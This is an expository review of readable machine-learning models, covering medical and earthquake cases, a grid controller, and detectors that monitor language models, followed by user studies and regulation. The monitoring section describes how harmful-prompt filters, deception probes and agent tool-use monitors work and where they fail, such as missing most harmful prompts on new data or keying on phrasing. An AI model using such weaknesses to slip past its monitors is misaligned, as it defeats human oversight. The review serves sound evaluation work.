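Readable models have proved most useful in the review before deployment. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning method trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern and decided it was too risky to use.

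*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted a boosted additive model, a forerunner of the EBM, to data from that project. Asthma also had a negative contribution in this model, as did a history of heart disease or chest pain. Doctors could see and edit these terms.

A random test split would not have exposed the asthma term, because the term makes predictions more accurate for patients who get the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses the score to send asthma patients home, removing the treatment that made them low-risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not help, since the model could learn the same pattern from patients' medication, whereas editing the term leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

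Such an edit can make a correct prediction wrong, as happened with the EBM for the Christchurch earthquake. At one site, 90 metres from a river, the ground shook strongly but didn't slide. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its table for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score. Physically, the contribution should have been positive, because strong shaking near a river makes sliding more likely. When Hsiao and colleagues replaced the suspect part of the table, the contribution became +3.2 and the model wrongly predicted a slide.

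Over the whole test set, the edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of sites, while missed slides fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model is still more trustworthy, because the basis for its predictions agrees with the physics and the original may have been right by accident.

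Their method may have caused some of the new false alarms. To repair a table, they added the two corrected curves together, scaled the sum to the table's old range and put it in the suspect cells. The model also still includes each curve separately, so it counts strong shaking twice in those cells. Keeping the single-feature effects out of the table, as purification does, would avoid this. On the Christchurch data, engineers who adopt the edited model accept nearly twice as many false alarms, and nobody has yet measured whether it generalises better. A test on a different earthquake would show whether it does.

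Hsiao and colleagues edited only the terms for which they had clear expectations. They left the table for elevation and shaking unchanged because nobody knew what shape it should have, even though it had the largest average effect in the original model.

### Warnings in surgery and in new hospitals

*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes a boosted-tree system that predicts in real time whether a patient's blood oxygen will soon fall too low and shows which factors raise or lower the risk. The team trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Anaesthesiologists then judged recorded cases with and without its help. From the results, the team estimated that if doctors currently anticipate 15% of these events, they would anticipate 30% with the system.

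The estimate comes from recordings, so it doesn't show that fewer patients ran short of oxygen. The doctors also saw the risk and the explanations together, and no comparison group saw only the risk, so we can't tell how much the explanations added.

A sepsis alarm sold by Epic shows how much performance can fall outside the developer's own data. The alarm used logistic regression, so its failure isn't evidence against boosted trees in particular. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The alarm raised an alert in 18% of stays yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right. Sepsis occurred in 7% of these stays, much more often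 than the event in the earlier calculation, which occurred in 1 in 1,000 windows.

A hospital would need to test an alarm based on boosted trees before relying on it. It can log the alarm's output for a few months without showing it to staff, then compare the log with what happened to the patients. If staff saw the alarms during the test, they might prevent the predicted events, and correct alarms would look false.

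### A readable controller that overloaded a power line

Some monitors also act on the system they monitor. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid by switching connections at its 14 substations. They then trained a single unboosted decision tree with 100 leaves to copy the network's choices. The tree kept the grid running for three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network and three when nobody intervened.

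In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, so neither the survival count nor the reward showed a failure.

The tree's upper levels suggest how this could happen. They mostly test which part of a substation a line or device is connected to. One leaf covers about 90% of the training samples and always outputs the same switching action. The neural network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that operators think in terms of connections and may find such rules easier to audit, but that the rules could fail when the same connections carry different loads.

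The recommended safeguards are blocking unsafe actions, simulating component failures, and operating cautiously in unfamiliar states. A separate check on line loading could reject a switching action before it happens, regardless of how the tree chose it.

### Monitoring language models

Developers also use boosted trees to check the input and output of language models. The trees are cheap enough to run on every request. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a LightGBM model that flags harmful prompts costs $2.77 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for a small language model trained for the same job. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) recommends XGBoost for monitoring AI agents for similar reasons, and suggests using several risk levels so that the response can match the risk.

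The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, which averages the activations over all the words of a prompt and takes a weighted sum. The paper's version adds products of activations, but computes them only when the weighted sum leaves the case uncertain. This improved accuracy over the usual probe by up to 10% on some models and kinds of harmful prompt.

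An LLM's activations can contain information that its words do not. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.998 and above for probes that detect deceptive answers. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored about 0.44 lower, close to chance.

Boosted trees can also use activations once they have been turned into features. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) use this approach to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a long list of features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. The team keeps the most informative features, takes each one's highest value in the answer, and fits a boosted model with one curve per feature. For Llama-2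 7B, the AUC was 0.84 on RAGTruth, a public benchmark, compared with 0.71 for two probes. The boosted model also outperformed XGBoost on the same features, so its readability did not reduce performance here.

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses more traditional engineered features. It divides the probability of each generated word among seven sources, such as the user's question and the supplied documents, then sorts these shares by part of speech. XGBoost models trained on the resulting 126 features reached an AUC of 0.91 for Mistral 7B on the same benchmark. SHAP values showed that an answer is more suspicious when the documents contribute little to its nouns.

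Part of these scores may come from recognising the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that, across RAGTruth's three tasks, Mistral 7B made unsupported claims in 93% of texts written from data tables, 65% of summaries and 38% of answers to questions. If the tasks are equally common, a detector that recognised only the task would reach an AUC of 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.69 for Llama-2 7B. By that standard, the two probes at 0.71 learned very little about individual answers, and the boosted detectors learned considerably more.

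Results on unfamiliar data vary widely. The table compares the LightGBM prompt filter with two other detectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests probes that recognise high-stakes conversations, and *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) applies an ensemble to statistical features to find false medical statements. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

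| Detector | Measure | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, harmful prompts | F1 | 0.968 | 0.412 |
| Probe on averaged activations, high-stakes conversations | AUC | 0.993 | 0.774 |
| Ensemble on statistical features, false medical statements | AUC | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The LightGBM filter found only 26% of the harmful prompts in the new data. Of the prompts it flagged, 99.6% were harmful, but so were 97% of all prompts in that test. The reported figures imply that it also flagged 3% to 4% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, only about 7% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful.

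The probe's drop in performance on new data may depend on the size of the language model, since earlier researchers reached about 0.96 on the same data with a probe on a much larger model. The medical detector's performance did not drop, but its new data were synthetic, which may have made them easier to classify.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between trees and probes. It studies language models that send each word through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and computes features from that process. The classifiers were trained on one set of questions and tested on five sets, three of them very different from the first. XGBoost did best for one language model, with an average AUC of 0.753, and logistic regression did best for the other, with 0.762. Using only the best single signal, such as the model's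 uncertainty about the next word, gave an AUC 0.12 to 0.20 lower. These results suggest that the features matter more than the choice between trees and logistic regression, though an AUC near 0.75 is still too low for an alarm on rare errors.

Inspecting a detector's weights can reveal that it has learned the wrong thing. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a detector meant to recognise harmful answers gave its highest weights to phrases such as "here are" and "you should". It was responding to an instructional style, so it would give a harmless recipe a high score. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses a monitor of AI agents' tool use whose features people can inspect, although probes on the raw activations predict better. Two of the monitor's leading features are labelled "legal and formal language" and "high-freq common words, punctuation".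 An engineer would struggle to tell from these labels whether the features are good reasons to expect a tool call.

### Whether readable models help people catch errors

Experiments with users are less encouraging than the pneumonia and earthquake cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants, over several experiments, to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at guessing what it would predict but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for example on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

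Professionals also have trouble using model explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about EBM curves and SHAP charts. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased model. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, so EBM curves might work better.

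The successes and failures involved different tasks. At Christchurch, specialists spent time on a few curves and knew what shape to expect. In the experiments, people judged one prediction after another. So a hospital has more reason to rely on readability when doctors review the whole alarm before use than when a nurse has seconds to respond. The hospital can also test its reviewers by reversing one curve in a copy of the model and seeing whether they find the error.

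### Legal requirements

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its accuracy and foreseeable risks. The system must record events automatically. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

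The Act doesn't require a readable model or name a method of explanation. A boosted ensemble with SHAP values could comply if users can interpret the output properly, but the experiments with data scientists suggest that this shouldn't be assumed.

An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). In the Act's original text, the second group includes medical devices whose safety an outside body has to assess.

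In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses signals from medical sensors, so a patient alarm that uses data from a bedside monitor would probably not qualify, even if its model were easy to read.

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices. The agencies ask developers to test how well people and the model perform together, and to monitor the model after deployment. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can also seek advance approval for planned changes such as retraining. The manufacturer's plan has to describe each change, how the manufacturer will test it, and how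 it could affect patients. For the patient alarm, the plan could specify how often to retrain, which wards to hold out for testing, and how many missed deteriorations would stop an update.
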